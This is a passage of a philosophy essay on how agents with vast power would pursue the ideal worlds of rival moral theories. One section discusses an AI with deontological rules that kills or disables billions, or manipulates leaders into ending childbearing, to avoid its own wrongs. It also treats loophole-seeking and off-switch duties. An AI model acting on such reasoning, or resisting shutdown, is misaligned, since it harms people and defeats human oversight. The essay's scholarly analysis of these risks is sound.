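These replies are weaker for a modern Buddhist who no longer believes in rebirth, because she cannot say that suffering continues after death. She still has the precept against killing, but some Mahāyāna Buddhists allow exceptions. In a well-known scripture, a ship's captain discovers that a passenger plans to murder 500 merchants. He kills the passenger, partly to save the merchants and partly to spare the passenger from rebirth in hell, and accepts that he may go to hell himself.

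A Buddhist could also hope that every being will reach nirvana peacefully. The Buddha refused to say whether an enlightened person exists after death, while many Mahāyāna Buddhists believe that buddhas remain active to help others. If nobody existed afterwards, a classical utilitarian would object much as she objects to what the world-exploder does, but she might be delighted by a universe of blissful buddhas.

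### Religious reasons not to maximise

Most religious traditions, like deontology, give people duties rather than a quantity to maximise. Jesus told his followers to make disciples of all nations, but he also told them to love their enemies. Rabbis have generally not sought converts, and a long Jewish tradition holds that righteous gentiles have a share in the world to come.

In Romans 3:8, Paul contemptuously rejects the accusation that he teaches "Let us do evil that good may come". Pope John Paul II used this verse in his encyclical *Veritatis Splendor* (1993) to argue that certain acts, including murder, slavery, torture and "attempts to coerce the spirit", are always wrong, whatever good they might do. He added that nobody can calculate all the consequences of an act. In his view, love of God and neighbour has no upper limit, but anybody who commits one of these acts fails to meet its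 minimum requirements.

This fully answers the reasoning behind suicide by proxy, because the murder is wrong even if both the killer and the child go to heaven. A theologian could add that anyone who plans a sin and its forgiveness together is presuming on God's mercy, which makes the repentance doubtful.

Paul's ban on doing evil for a good purpose is a less complete answer to religious coercion, because it protects people only from treatment the believer already regards as evil. Augustine and Aquinas knew Paul's letter very well, but they regarded fines, exile and executions as medicine or justified punishment, not as evils. Catholic teaching on coercion changed greatly between Aquinas and John Paul II without any change in the verse.

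The Second Vatican Council marked that change in its declaration *Dignitatis Humanae* (1965). The council taught that faith is free by its nature and that, within the limits of public order, nobody may force people to act against their consciences in religious matters. A verse in the Qur'an similarly states that there is no compulsion in religion, though Muslim jurists have disagreed about how widely it applies.

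John Locke argued in 1689 that force cannot produce real belief, so persecution cannot save souls. The clergyman Jonas Proast answered that force can work indirectly, by making people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, a process Augustine had also described. Locke's argument would be weaker still against an optimiser that could change beliefs by altering people's brains, unless God refused to count such beliefs as faith. The council's main argument does not have this weakness, because it rests on human dignity. If people have a right to seek the truth for themselves, forcing them is wrong even when it produces real belief.

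Believers may also say that the final outcome belongs to God. In a parable in Matthew's gospel, servants offer to pull the weeds out of a wheat field, but the owner tells them to let both grow until the harvest, in case they uproot the wheat. A believer who trusts God with the harvest has no need to take control of the world. But Aquinas again found an exception. He thought the owner's order applied only when pulling up the weeds would endanger the wheat, so rulers could execute heretics if no faithful people would suffer for it. An optimiser that could eliminate its targets without harming anyone else could defend doing so in the same way.

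### Whether a hedonist would object to heaven

A hedonist need not abhor heaven, even if a religious believer must abhor the universe of euphoric tissue. Aquinas believed that perfect happiness consists in seeing God directly, and that this brings a delight nobody can lose. If he was right, people in heaven have exactly what a hedonist wants.

Bernard Williams argued in a 1973 essay that an endless life would eventually be tedious for anyone with a recognisable human character. His example was an opera character who has grown cold and bored by the age of 342. Centuries earlier, Aquinas had answered the worry that even the best experience would become boring. He wrote that nothing we look at with wonder can become tiresome, and that no created mind can ever fully understand God.

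A hedonist also could not complain that heaven wastes resources, as she might about a future of art and friendship, because God does not need to choose between making saints happy and making hedonium. Her main objection would be to hell. The supplement to Aquinas's *Summa*, which his followers compiled from his earlier writings, even says that the blessed can see the sufferings of the damned and that this makes their own happiness more delightful. A hedonist would regard endless torment as a catastrophe, whatever the damned had done, but she would not have this objection if everyone were eventually saved, as the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa hoped.

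The hedonist would judge this differently if there is no God and a religious optimiser builds the cubes himself. The singers might enjoy their work about as much as people enjoy a good choir practice. If they were somewhat happier than people are today, she would still consider the result a near-total loss, because the same matter could have produced far more pleasure. If they were bored or forced to sing, the result could be outright harmful. So much of her disagreement with Aquinas about heaven is about whether God exists and what seeing him would be like. Even if they settled those questions, they would still disagree about euphoric tissue, because Aquinas thought that delight is the enjoyment of a good that a person has attained, and the tissue has attained nothing.

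## Moral theories built on rules and rights

A hedonist can optimise for pleasure, and a believer who cares only about salvation can optimise for saved souls. It is less obvious what a person with vast power would optimise for if her moral theory consisted of rules against killing, theft and fraud. The answer depends on whether she regards people's rights as limits on her own conduct or as a goal to pursue throughout the world.

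### One murder to prevent five

Suppose that a mob is about to murder five innocent people, and a sheriff can stop it only by killing a sixth innocent person, whom the mob wrongly blames for a crime. Under a utilitarianism of rights, the sheriff should aim for as few murders as possible, so he should kill the one to save the five. Nozick thought that rights are instead side constraints, so the sheriff must not kill even to prevent more murders. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, this does not leave the sheriff with conflicting duties, because Nozick thought that people must not kill but need not prevent others from killing.

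Nozick's reason was that people are separate. A woman who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more pain later, and she is the one who benefits. If the sheriff kills one person for the sake of five, that person gets nothing in return. Nozick wrote that this "uses him and benefits the others". He also thought people deserve this protection because they can shape their lives by an overall plan, the capacity that Essential Scholars (2022) says side constraints protect.

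A utilitarian can answer that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it, and that the dentist's patient is just a case involving one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* makes this objection and adds that Nozick's argument has a gap, because even if nobody has a reason to sacrifice himself for others, it does not follow that others wrong him by sacrificing him. Nozick would say that the sheriff does not use the mob's five victims by leaving them to the mob, but they are also separate people with one life each.

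The argument against extreme optimisation depends on every theory having an ideal world, so it does not apply to someone who believes only in side constraints. But most deontologists also believe in a duty to help others. If such a person had vast power, she would have a reason to improve the world, and her ideal world would be the best one she could reach without breaking those constraints. If she also thought pleasure was the only good, she might leave the Earth alone and turn every lifeless planet into hedonium.

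### Disasters that nobody may prevent

In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant considered a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is inside. Kant held that you must not lie, even to the murderer. He argued that if you say your friend has gone, and your friend has in fact slipped out, the murderer may meet him in the street, and you will share the blame for his death. Kant held that if you tell the truth, you are not to blame for what follows.

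Few philosophers accept this conclusion. Christine Korsgaard suggested in 1986 that Kantians need special principles for dealing with evil, much as countries need laws of war. On her view, a lie is permissible when honesty would make you "a tool of evil". This exception saves the friend, but it also lets people break a rule whenever they judge that they are facing evil.

An absolute ban on killing the innocent can have far worse results. If killing one innocent carrier were the only way to stop a plague that would kill a billion people, an absolutist would have to let the billion die. Almost everyone, including utilitarians, would call this a catastrophe. But the absolutist did not cause the plague and, unlike a utilitarian who replaces humanity with hedonium, she has not made anyone worse off than they would have been without her.

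### Absolute rules and small risks

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised a different problem for absolute rules. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. If he means to kill them, you may shoot him in their defence. If he has no idea what he is doing, he is innocent, and an absolutist may not kill him. You cannot be sure which is true. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three rules that an absolutist could adopt:

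- Never shoot if there is any chance that the skier is innocent. Nearly every act carries some chance of killing an innocent person, so this reasoning would also forbid driving a car.
- Refuse to shoot only if the skier is certainly innocent. Since people are almost never certain of such things, the ban on killing would hardly ever apply.
- Refuse to shoot if the probability that he is innocent exceeds some threshold, such as 5 per cent.

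The threshold is the most sensible of these, but it leads to a contradiction. Suppose that two skiers threaten separate groups, and that each has a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. You may shoot either. The chance that at least one of them is innocent is

$$1 - 0.96^2 = 7.84\%$$

which is over the threshold, so you may not shoot both. This would trouble someone with vast power constantly. After a hundred such shootings, the chance of having killed an innocent person is about 98 per cent.

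Huemer finds the same difficulty in criminal justice. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But any state that convicts defendants on less than certain evidence knows it will punish some innocent people, so her rule seems to forbid criminal courts.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that moral constraints protect individual people, not groups. Each skier has a claim against you, but the two together have no further claim. This view removes the contradiction. It also implies that you could shoot a thousand people who each had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent without breaking any rule, even though you would expect to kill about 40 innocent people.

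The threshold also looks arbitrary, since nobody has explained why it should be 5 per cent and not 6. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives one from how an absolutist ranks possible results. Suppose you can't remember whether you promised to help a friend paint her house this afternoon, and you would rather go to a big game. If promises bind absolutely, the results from best to worst are painting when you promised to, going to the game when you made no promise, painting when you made no promise, and going to the game when you promised to paint. Once the chance that you promised reaches 50 per cent, painting gives you at least as good a chance as the game of doing as well as any given result on this list, and sometimes a better one, so Tarsney's threshold is 50 per cent. But in the skier's case, this would rule out shooting him only if he was at least as likely to be innocent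 as guilty, which seems far too lax.

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington suggests that an agent should estimate the expected seriousness of any violation an act might involve, then round the result. When a small risk rounds to zero, the agent can decide by the consequences. A one-in-a-million chance of killing one person might round to zero, but the same chance of killing a billion people would not, because the expected number of deaths is a thousand.

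This proposal has a strange result of its own. Barrington imagines Ronnie aiming a revolver at Amber, with one of its 100 chambers loaded. If the loaded chamber is next, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but save many other people. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. If Ronnie knows the loaded chamber is next, he should not fire, because he must not kill. If he knows it isn't, he has no reason to fire. But if he doesn't know, the 1 per cent risk rounds to zero and he should fire. Barrington thinks an absolutist can accept this, because Ronnie is uncertain enough that the ban on killing doesn't apply, but he still has a chance of saving lives.

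### Threshold deontology

Many deontologists avoid Kant's conclusion by allowing rules to give way when enough is at stake. On this view, known as threshold deontology, killing one person to save five is wrong, but killing one to save a million may be permissible. Nozick left room for such an exception when he mentioned avoiding "catastrophic moral horror". Arneson (2011), in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism*, criticises Nozick for sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". A threshold is a natural way to give rights great weight without making them absolute.

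Any exact threshold has odd effects. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the sheriff must let a mob kill 999 people but may kill an innocent person to save 1,000. A defender could answer that the law also needs exact lines, such as the voting age, and that nobody considers them pointless for being exact.

For someone with vast power, what counts towards the threshold for overriding a right matters more. If lost benefits count, she will nearly always be above it. When she could fill the galaxy with happy beings, sparing one person who stands in her way might prevent trillions of good lives, so the right to life would protect nobody. She will seldom reach the threshold if only disasters that threaten people already alive count. Threshold deontologists mostly discuss cases involving bombs and trolleys, where the two versions give similar answers.

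### Rights as a goal

The ideal world under a utilitarianism of rights may have nobody in it, because nobody can violate the rights of people who do not exist. Suppose an optimiser wants to minimise the number of murders in the whole of history, and people will go on committing about half a million a year. If she killed all eight billion people now, there would be fewer murders in total than if humanity lasted more than another 16,000 years. She could avoid most of those eight billion murders by secretly sterilising everyone instead. If she were powerful enough to stop every crime without violating anyone's rights, she would do better still, and the world could remain full of people.

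That happier result is impossible if having a child violates a right. An argument Seana Shiffrin made in 1999 points in this direction. She imagined a rich man who drops gold bars from a plane as gifts to strangers, and one bar breaks a man's arm. The injured man is much better off overall, but Shiffrin argued that the donor still wronged him, because saving someone from greater harm can justify injuring him without his consent, while merely giving him a benefit cannot. Parents likewise expose a child to illness, grief and death without her consent, and she would have suffered no harm if they had not created her. Shiffrin did not conclude that having children is always wrong, though other philosophers have.

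David Benatar did draw that conclusion in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006). He argued that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. So a person who never exists avoids every pain and loses nothing. Benatar also thought most lives are much worse than people believe, and that it would be better if humanity died out soon. A critic can reply that if the absence of pain is good when nobody exists, the absence of pleasure should be bad then too.

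Deontologists can reach a similar conclusion without Benatar's bleak view of life. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, gives this version:

1. To have a child is to bring about a life that will contain both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a kind of harm, and causing pleasure is a kind of benefit.
3. An act that harms someone is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
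4. The benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

Most people will find the third step plausible when they think of hitting strangers, but much less so for having babies. A deontologist could weaken it so that harm counts only twice as much as benefit, and then most births might be permissible. But D'Alessandro warns that the closer a deontologist comes to weighing harm and benefit equally, the more her theory resembles consequentialism.

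Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill take similar principles further. If you drive to the shops, you slightly change when other people get home and conceive children, and so which children are born. Some of those children will suffer badly, partly as a result of your drive. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, you should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill mean this as a challenge to deontologists, not as advice. D'Alessandro favours a reply by Charlotte Unruh, who holds that causing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act increases someone's prior risk of harm.

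If having children is wrong, the implications depend on how one understands rights. Someone who treats rights as side constraints will not have children, but those constraints also forbid her to sterilise her neighbours. Benatar likewise wanted humanity to die out by having fewer children, not by killing anybody. But someone who wants to minimise rights violations has a reason to prevent all future births by force.

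### Rewriting rules as goals

Some philosophers believe that any plausible moral theory can be restated as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. Restating a theory this way is called consequentialising. The philosopher first identifies which acts the original theory permits. She then treats the act itself as part of its outcome, and ranks outcomes so that permissible acts always lead to the best one available.

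An ordinary ranking of outcomes cannot justify the sheriff's refusal to kill, since five murders are worse than one. The philosopher therefore uses agent-relative value, which depends on whose point of view one takes. From the sheriff's point of view, a world in which he has murdered one person is worse than a world in which other people have murdered five, so he does best by refusing to kill.

Even the goal of minimising one's own murders may be too simple. Suppose the sheriff knows that he will murder five people next year unless he murders one today. To keep his own total low, he should kill today. Many deontologists would still forbid it, so they need a ranking that gives the murder he could commit now more weight than his later ones.

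Nozick called this kind of move gimmicky. Paul Hurley objects that the ranking can become an "explanatory fifth wheel", because a philosopher who chose it to fit what she already knew, that the sheriff must not kill, cannot use it to explain why he must not. Parfit complained that the method does not use "good" in any ordinary sense. Few people would say that five murders are a better outcome than one just because someone else commits them.

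Douglas Portmore replies that people can revise their judgements about right acts and good outcomes together until they fit, so the ranking of outcomes need not simply copy a list of rules. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics* defends the method on similar grounds, but accepts that a consequentialised theory and the original explain differently why acts are wrong, even when they forbid the same acts.

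Consequentialising therefore does little to support the assumption that every theory has an ideal world. If the rewritten theory matches the original rules, the sheriff, the mob and everyone else each have their own ranking of worlds, and a powerful agent will behave exactly as those rules require. If it leaves something out, such as the special weight the rules give to what she does now, she may behave very differently.

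### Rule-following by a powerful AI system

D'Alessandro argues that an AI system with deontological principles could be dangerous, partly because it might try to minimise the wrongs it commits itself. Suppose such a system believes that creating people is wrong and expects humans to use it to settle other galaxies. It may then prefer to kill or disable about 10 billion people today over helping to create 10<sup>23</sup> or more later. Some philosophers defend a duty to commit a smaller wrong now to avoid committing larger ones later.

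A system that refuses to commit any wrong could still try to persuade people to stop having children. An extremely persuasive system might need to convince only a few leaders. D'Alessandro thinks extinction would be a tragedy even if people agreed to it under such influence. He doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between brilliant persuasion and manipulation, so a rule against manipulation might not prevent this outcome.

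He also considers deontologists who deny that numbers matter. Some of them would choose whom to save by a coin toss weighted by the number of people on each side. If the choice were between losing everyone and losing half the population, this method would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

In most of D'Alessandro's examples, the system must first conclude that having children is wrong. A human deontologist who reached that conclusion would probably look for a mistake in her premises. D'Alessandro does not think we can rely on an AI system to have the same common sense. That may be true, but a lack of common sense would make almost any moral theory dangerous, not just deontology.

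Barrington argues the opposite, that absolute bans would make powerful AI systems safer whatever their other goals. One of his arguments is that a system that aims to kill millions is much more likely to be faulty than right. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a fault will give a system this goal, and one chance in a million that the killing would really be right. If the system turns out to have the goal, a fault is about a thousand times as likely to be the reason as a correct moral discovery, so it is better to forbid the killing in advance. The same reasoning applies to a human ruler whose moral theory requires her to kill millions.

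Barrington also thinks that absolute duties could help people keep control of an AI system. The system could have a duty not to interfere with its off switch and a duty to shut down when someone presses it, even if it would prefer to keep running. He suggests that designers might build the system in two parts, one that proposes plans and one that vetoes any with too great a risk of breaking a rule.

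Barrington admits that a system might look for loopholes. If the rule forbade only killing, the system might make people so miserable that they killed themselves. A ban on killing would stop the extermination that D'Alessandro fears, but it would not stop a system from persuading people not to have children. D'Alessandro also warns that extra bans may conflict with a system's existing duties. If a system believes it can avoid doing harm only by campaigning against having children, and a new rule forbids the campaign, it is unclear what the system should do. This problem arises for a system that already has a complete deontological theory, whereas Barrington proposes adding only a few bans to a system that otherwise pursues ordinary goals.

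### Moral saints

Susan Wolf raised a similar worry about a single life in *Moral Saints* (1982). She defined a moral saint as someone whose every action is as morally good as possible, and said she was glad that neither she nor the people she cared about most were moral saints. A person who spends all his time feeding the hungry and healing the sick has none left for reading novels, playing the oboe or improving his tennis. None of these activities is wrong, but there is always something morally better to do. Wolf also expected him to be dull company, because he must avoid cruel or cynical jokes.

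Wolf thought that both utilitarian and Kantian ideals lead to lives of this kind. A theory that contained only side constraints would not, because a person can respect everyone's rights by doing nothing. The pressure to become a saint comes from a duty to help others that has no upper limit. Robert Adams replied in 1984 that real saints, such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, were nothing like the bland figure Wolf described. But they were not trying to make every action as morally good as possible, so his examples do not show that someone who tried to would live well.

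Wolf thought people can reasonably judge their lives by nonmoral standards as well as moral ones, and that a person may be "perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral". She did not conclude that moral theories should demand less.

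## How much one theory loses in another's ideal world

The fifth premise, that each theory's ideal world is catastrophic by the standards of the others, is a claim about how much people would lose. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill devised a scale that can measure such losses, though they were asking the somewhat different question of how likely humanity is to reach an excellent future without deliberately aiming for one.

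### From extinction to the best feasible future

On this scale, near-term extinction scores 0 and a best feasible future scores 1. A best feasible future is at least as good as 99.99 per cent of the futures humanity might have, by the scorer's standards.

The scores in between come from comparing a guaranteed future with a gamble that gives a probability *p* of a best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction. If someone thinks the two are equally good when *p* is 0.3, the guaranteed future scores 0.3. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it scores above 0.9. They add that a person can rank the gamble higher and still think it wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives.

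Their main test case is a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody else. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an online summary of the essay, they compare having this for certain with a gamble that gives a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuitions strongly favour the certain utopia, which would therefore score more than 0.1.

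They conclude that this intuition is mistaken. One reason they give is that people tend to believe the next attainable improvement will give them nearly everything they need, then reset their expectations once they have it. This is weak evidence, because people who get used to a wonderful world may stop appreciating it even though it is as wonderful as before.

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse said that the scale can make a future with a score of 0.00001 sound barren, even though such a future could be wildly better than today's world and all the joy and discovery in it would be real.

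The present world has no fixed place on the scale. In the earlier example, where a theory gives today's world 10 points and its ideal world a million, today's world scores 0.00001 if extinction gets no points. Destroying everything of value that now exists would lower the score by 0.00001, while falling a tenth short of perfection would lower it by 10,000 times as much. Near-total loss and outright harm therefore get almost the same score, and telling them apart requires a separate check of whether a world scores lower than the present one.

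The essay's main image is an expedition to a small island, which represents a near-ideal future. A participant in the thread preferred to think of society as a ship moving through better and worse regions of the sea, and asked why anyone should steer for an island that they will probably miss. Moorhouse accepted that life on board can go well or badly whether or not the ship arrives.

Some moral views don't fit the scale. A strict negative utilitarian thinks that no future can be better than extinction, so 0 and 1 would be the same for her. If salvation is infinitely valuable, every world of finite value scores 0. A strict rights theorist may not rank worlds at all. MacAskill (2025) suspects in *Better Futures* that even a rights theorist needs some substitute for the idea of a good outcome. Otherwise she could not say that a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a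 billion somewhat unhappy people.

### Linear theories

Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views by how the greatest attainable value grows with resources. On a linear theory, using twice the resources equally well produces twice the value. They estimate that humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. An otherwise perfect society that never left the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one part in 20 billion of the attainable value. A common-sense utopia around a single star would achieve far less, since those galaxies contain about 10<sup>22</sup> stars.

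Filling the galaxies with happy people might also fall far short of the best outcome. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the best use of a given amount of matter probably produces far more value than almost any other use. They mention Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky, who said much the same about the bliss he felt with his epilepsy. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either writer would have made the trade, and people's ratings of remembered intensity are weak evidence about what other kinds of mind could feel.

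If they are right, followers of a linear theory would usually lose nearly all possible value in another theory's ideal world, even if that world were as large as possible. Suppose an optimiser fills every galaxy with artists and their friends. If each unit of matter gives a thousandth of the pleasure it would give as hedonium, a total hedonist will score this universe at 0.001. She may still think it trillions of times better than the present world.

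Two people can agree about what makes any single year good and still want very different futures. In a variant of one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, one person discounts value by 2 per cent for each year after 2100, and the other does not discount it. An optimiser could improve the year 2101 by one unit, but only by making each of the million years from 2300 onwards half a unit worse. The first person values the later losses at about 0.44 units in total, so they accept the trade. The second person counts those losses in full, which makes the trade a net loss of nearly 500,000 units.

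### Bounded theories

Linear theories rank some gambles in ways most people find absurd. They imply, for example, that a one-in-100,000 chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. This is one reason to prefer a bounded theory, on which value cannot rise above some limit. If that limit is low enough, someone who holds the theory could be almost fully satisfied with a small part of the universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the common-sense utopia an illustrative score of 0.8 on such a view.

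The limit's effect depends on what it applies to. If it applies to the value of the whole universe, which may be infinite and probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity can add only a tiny fraction to the total. A short enough piece of any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so in practice a person with this view would behave as if her theory were linear.

To be easily satisfied, she must instead put a limit on the difference humanity makes. Oddly, she may then prefer one plan to another even though the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

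She must also decide how to combine goods and bads. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish two methods. In separate counting, she applies one limit to the total goods and another to the total bads, then adds the results. In joint counting, she subtracts the bads from the goods, then applies a limit to what remains. Their example compares a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a world with 5 units of good and no bad.

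Suppose, for example, that *x* units of good are worth *x*/(*x* + 1) and *x* units of bad are worth −*x*/(*x* + 1). The first unit of good is then worth 0.5, each further unit is worth less than the one before, and the total never reaches 1.

| World | Separate counting | Joint counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 goods, 1 bad | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 9/10 = 0.90 |
| 5 goods, no bads | 5/6 = 0.83 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

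Someone who counts goods and bads separately prefers the smaller, flawless world, because the larger world's extra goods add less than 0.08 and its single bad subtracts 0.5. Someone who counts them jointly prefers the larger world.

The difference is much greater in a large civilisation. Let each unit be a whole star system, so that a common-sense utopia around one star scores 0.5. Suppose people settle all 10<sup>22</sup> stars, and life is wonderful around every star but one, where it is miserable. Under separate counting, this civilisation scores slightly less than the single utopia. If life is miserable around nine stars, it scores 0.1. One star in 10<sup>22</sup> is the same share as about four millionths of a cent out of the world's total wealth, which Moorhouse and MacAskill assume is $400 trillion. They also think it plausible that there is no limit on how bad things can get, in which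 case enough misery would outweigh any amount of good.

A person who counts separately could therefore be appalled by almost anyone else's ideal world. For example, if she regards cruelty to animals as bad, she would find a free society spread over a billion galaxies acceptable only if it contained almost no such cruelty anywhere.

OscarD, commenting on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, objected that counting goods and bads separately requires a unit, and that it is hard to say whether this should be a moment, a life or a galaxy. For example, a happy life with one week of toothache contains no bads if the unit is a life, but thousands if the unit is a moment.

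Joint counting avoids this extreme sensitivity, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it strange that a small change can still matter so much. If a million galaxies of happiness exactly cancel out a million galaxies of misery, the result is no better than extinction. Adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would then raise the score from 0 to 0.5.

OscarD suggested avoiding this by multiplying people's average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population increases, so that one more happy star system hardly affects the result. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a similar theory, and agreed that it solves this problem. But he thought the limit would again have to apply to humanity's own contribution, and that the theory would probably make early extinction look very attractive. Many bounded theories share this second problem, because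 if good is limited but bad is not, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a eutopia. OscarD accepted these points and said he leaned towards adding up total welfare anyway.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are "fussy", meaning that only a narrow range of likely futures would be mostly great by their standards. But many people can hold a view that makes up only a small part of a philosopher's classification. Moorhouse described someone who is content if her own "neck of the woods" is as she wants it and the rest of the universe contains nothing repugnant. He thought such views were harder to defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed". If many people think this way, a rival's ideal world could suit them very well, provided the rival left their part of the universe alone.

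### Value as a product of factors

Many people care about several things at once and think that a world without any one of them is worth little. They may see almost no value in a universe of happy, free people who are all identical, or in one with a wide variety of happy drones engineered for their tasks. Moorhouse and MacAskill represent this attitude by multiplication. In their simplest model, five factors each get a random score between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely and no connection between the factors. The value of a future is the product of the five scores. The average score for each factor is 0.5, so the average value of a future is

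$$0.5^5 \approx 0.03$$

Three-quarters of futures score below 0.034, while the best one in a thousand score above about 0.48. A best feasible future, by the essay's definition the best one in 10,000, would score about 0.64 in this model. Only about six futures in a thousand score at least half that.

One failure can ruin an otherwise very good world if the world's value is the product of several factors. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of six factors that score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The scores average 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Someone who adds the factors will be fairly pleased with this world, whereas someone who multiplies them will think that nearly all the value has been lost.

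Someone who values a world by multiplying its scores for happiness, autonomy and variety has good reason to fear an optimiser with a simpler theory. A hedonist will give up autonomy and variety whenever they reduce pleasure at all, so her ideal world might score 1 for happiness but almost 0 for autonomy and variety, which would make the product almost 0.

Some factors may have no setting that everyone can accept. For example, a future society might let people own conscious digital minds as they own software today. The minds might then have much worse lives than they could have had. If society instead gives them full voting rights, they may soon outnumber humans and control almost everything, which would be a disaster to anyone who places special value on human ways of life.

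Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the paper on digital minds discussed earlier, criticised the practical lesson people might draw from this model. If the future's value depends on very many factors, he wrote, people who try to improve it will still get many of them wrong. They might raise its value tenfold, from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the best possible value, and still miss nearly all of it. He thought it more important to protect futures in which people would systematically get things right through wealth, better reasoning and better bargaining.

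MacAskill replied that Shulman's argument works if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. He added that people could try to improve all the factors together. Moorhouse noted that making the factors more correlated raises the expected value of the future even if no single factor improves on average. In the five-factor model, if all five always had the same score, the average value would be one-sixth instead of one thirty-second.

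Shulman's objection also affects the fifth premise. Suppose a person's theory depends on a hundred unconnected factors. A rival's ideal world will almost certainly score close to 0 by her standards, but so will practically any other future, including one planned by people who share her theory. She would therefore probably have missed nearly everything of value even without the rival.

### Four theories judged by one another

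The table below is the author's own application of the three grades of loss to four theories, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are not responsible for its verdicts. It relies on these assumptions:

- The total hedonist has a linear theory and turns everything she can reach into hedonium, including the Earth.
- The religious optimiser thinks that more worship is always better and fills the galaxies with worshippers, using force on anyone who refuses. Many believers reject both the aim and the method.
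- The rights theorist believes only in side constraints. She has no ideal world in the strict sense, so the table uses a universe in which people do as they please and nobody violates anyone's rights.
- The common-sense theorist sets a low limit on value, counts goods and bads jointly, and wants the common-sense utopia around one star.

| Judge | Hedonist's world | Religious world | Rights theorist's world | Common-sense world |
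|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total hedonist | – | Near-total loss: singing produces far less pleasure than hedonium | Near-total loss: most people use their property for other things | Near-total loss: nearly all the stars go unused |
| Religious ethic | Outright harm: nobody is left to worship | – | Near-total loss: many people choose not to worship | Near-total loss: worship is optional and confined to one star |
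| Rights theory | Outright harm: the optimiser kills people and takes their property | Outright harm: the optimiser forces people to worship | – | Shortfall: people may do "almost anything" harmless, but not everything |
| Bounded common sense | Outright harm: every human life ends | Outright harm: people lose their freedom and most of what they enjoy | Shortfall: people are rich and free, but nobody has to help an orphan | – |

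Five of the twelve verdicts are outright harm, five are near-total loss and two are shortfalls. The fifth premise is true in ten of these cases if missing nearly all attainable value counts as a catastrophe, but false in most of them if a catastrophe has to leave the world worse than it was before.

The hedonist loses almost all the happiness that was possible in each of the other three ideal worlds, though each probably contains more happiness than the world does today. But her own ideal world does outright harm by everyone else's standards, mostly because of what she does to people who already exist.

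Slightly different assumptions would change several verdicts. If everyone joined the religious world freely, the rights theorist could not object to it, and the common-sense theorist might think it somewhat narrow but much better than the present. If the common-sense theorist counted goods and bads separately, a few star systems of neglected orphans would be enough to make the rights theorist's world a near-total loss for her, rather than a shortfall.

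The totals also depend on which theories the table includes. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention environmentalists who might want most of the universe to stay a nature reserve forever. They might regard any widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe, even by free and happy people who harmed nobody. Someone who thinks a planet of flourishing lives is better than bare rock would say the reserve wastes almost everything.

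## Whether extreme cases count against a theory

A moral theory's ideal world can repel its own supporters as well as supporters of rival theories. A hedonist might be horrified by a description of hedonium and have to decide whether to give up hedonism or ignore the feeling.

### Realists and subjectivists

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander wrote that the difficulty arises only for "ethical subjectivists like myself". Subjectivists think that moral claims depend on the attitudes, perhaps idealised, of the people who make them. He advised ethical naturalists, who think that moral facts are facts about the natural world, to do "the thing that's actually ethical". The same advice would suit any moral realist, who thinks that some moral claims are true whatever people think or want. If hedonium really is the best use of matter, a realist can treat her horror at it as a mistake, like the disbelief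 of people who first heard that the Earth moves.

The subjectivist's task is easier in one respect, because her horror is one of the attitudes that determine whether hedonism is true for her, and it may be enough to make hedonism false. For a realist, horror is at most evidence about whether hedonism is true. Alexander's difficulty is that his attitudes also count against the alternatives.

The realist still has to find out which theory is true. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, considered how a machine should make decisions for people whose moral views conflict. Its designers could choose the moral theory they believe is true and have the machine apply it. If they choose correctly, the machine does what is objectively right. Robinson called this approach risky and found it hard to name anyone who recommends it. A human ruler who sets out to do what is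 actually ethical also risks choosing the wrong theory.

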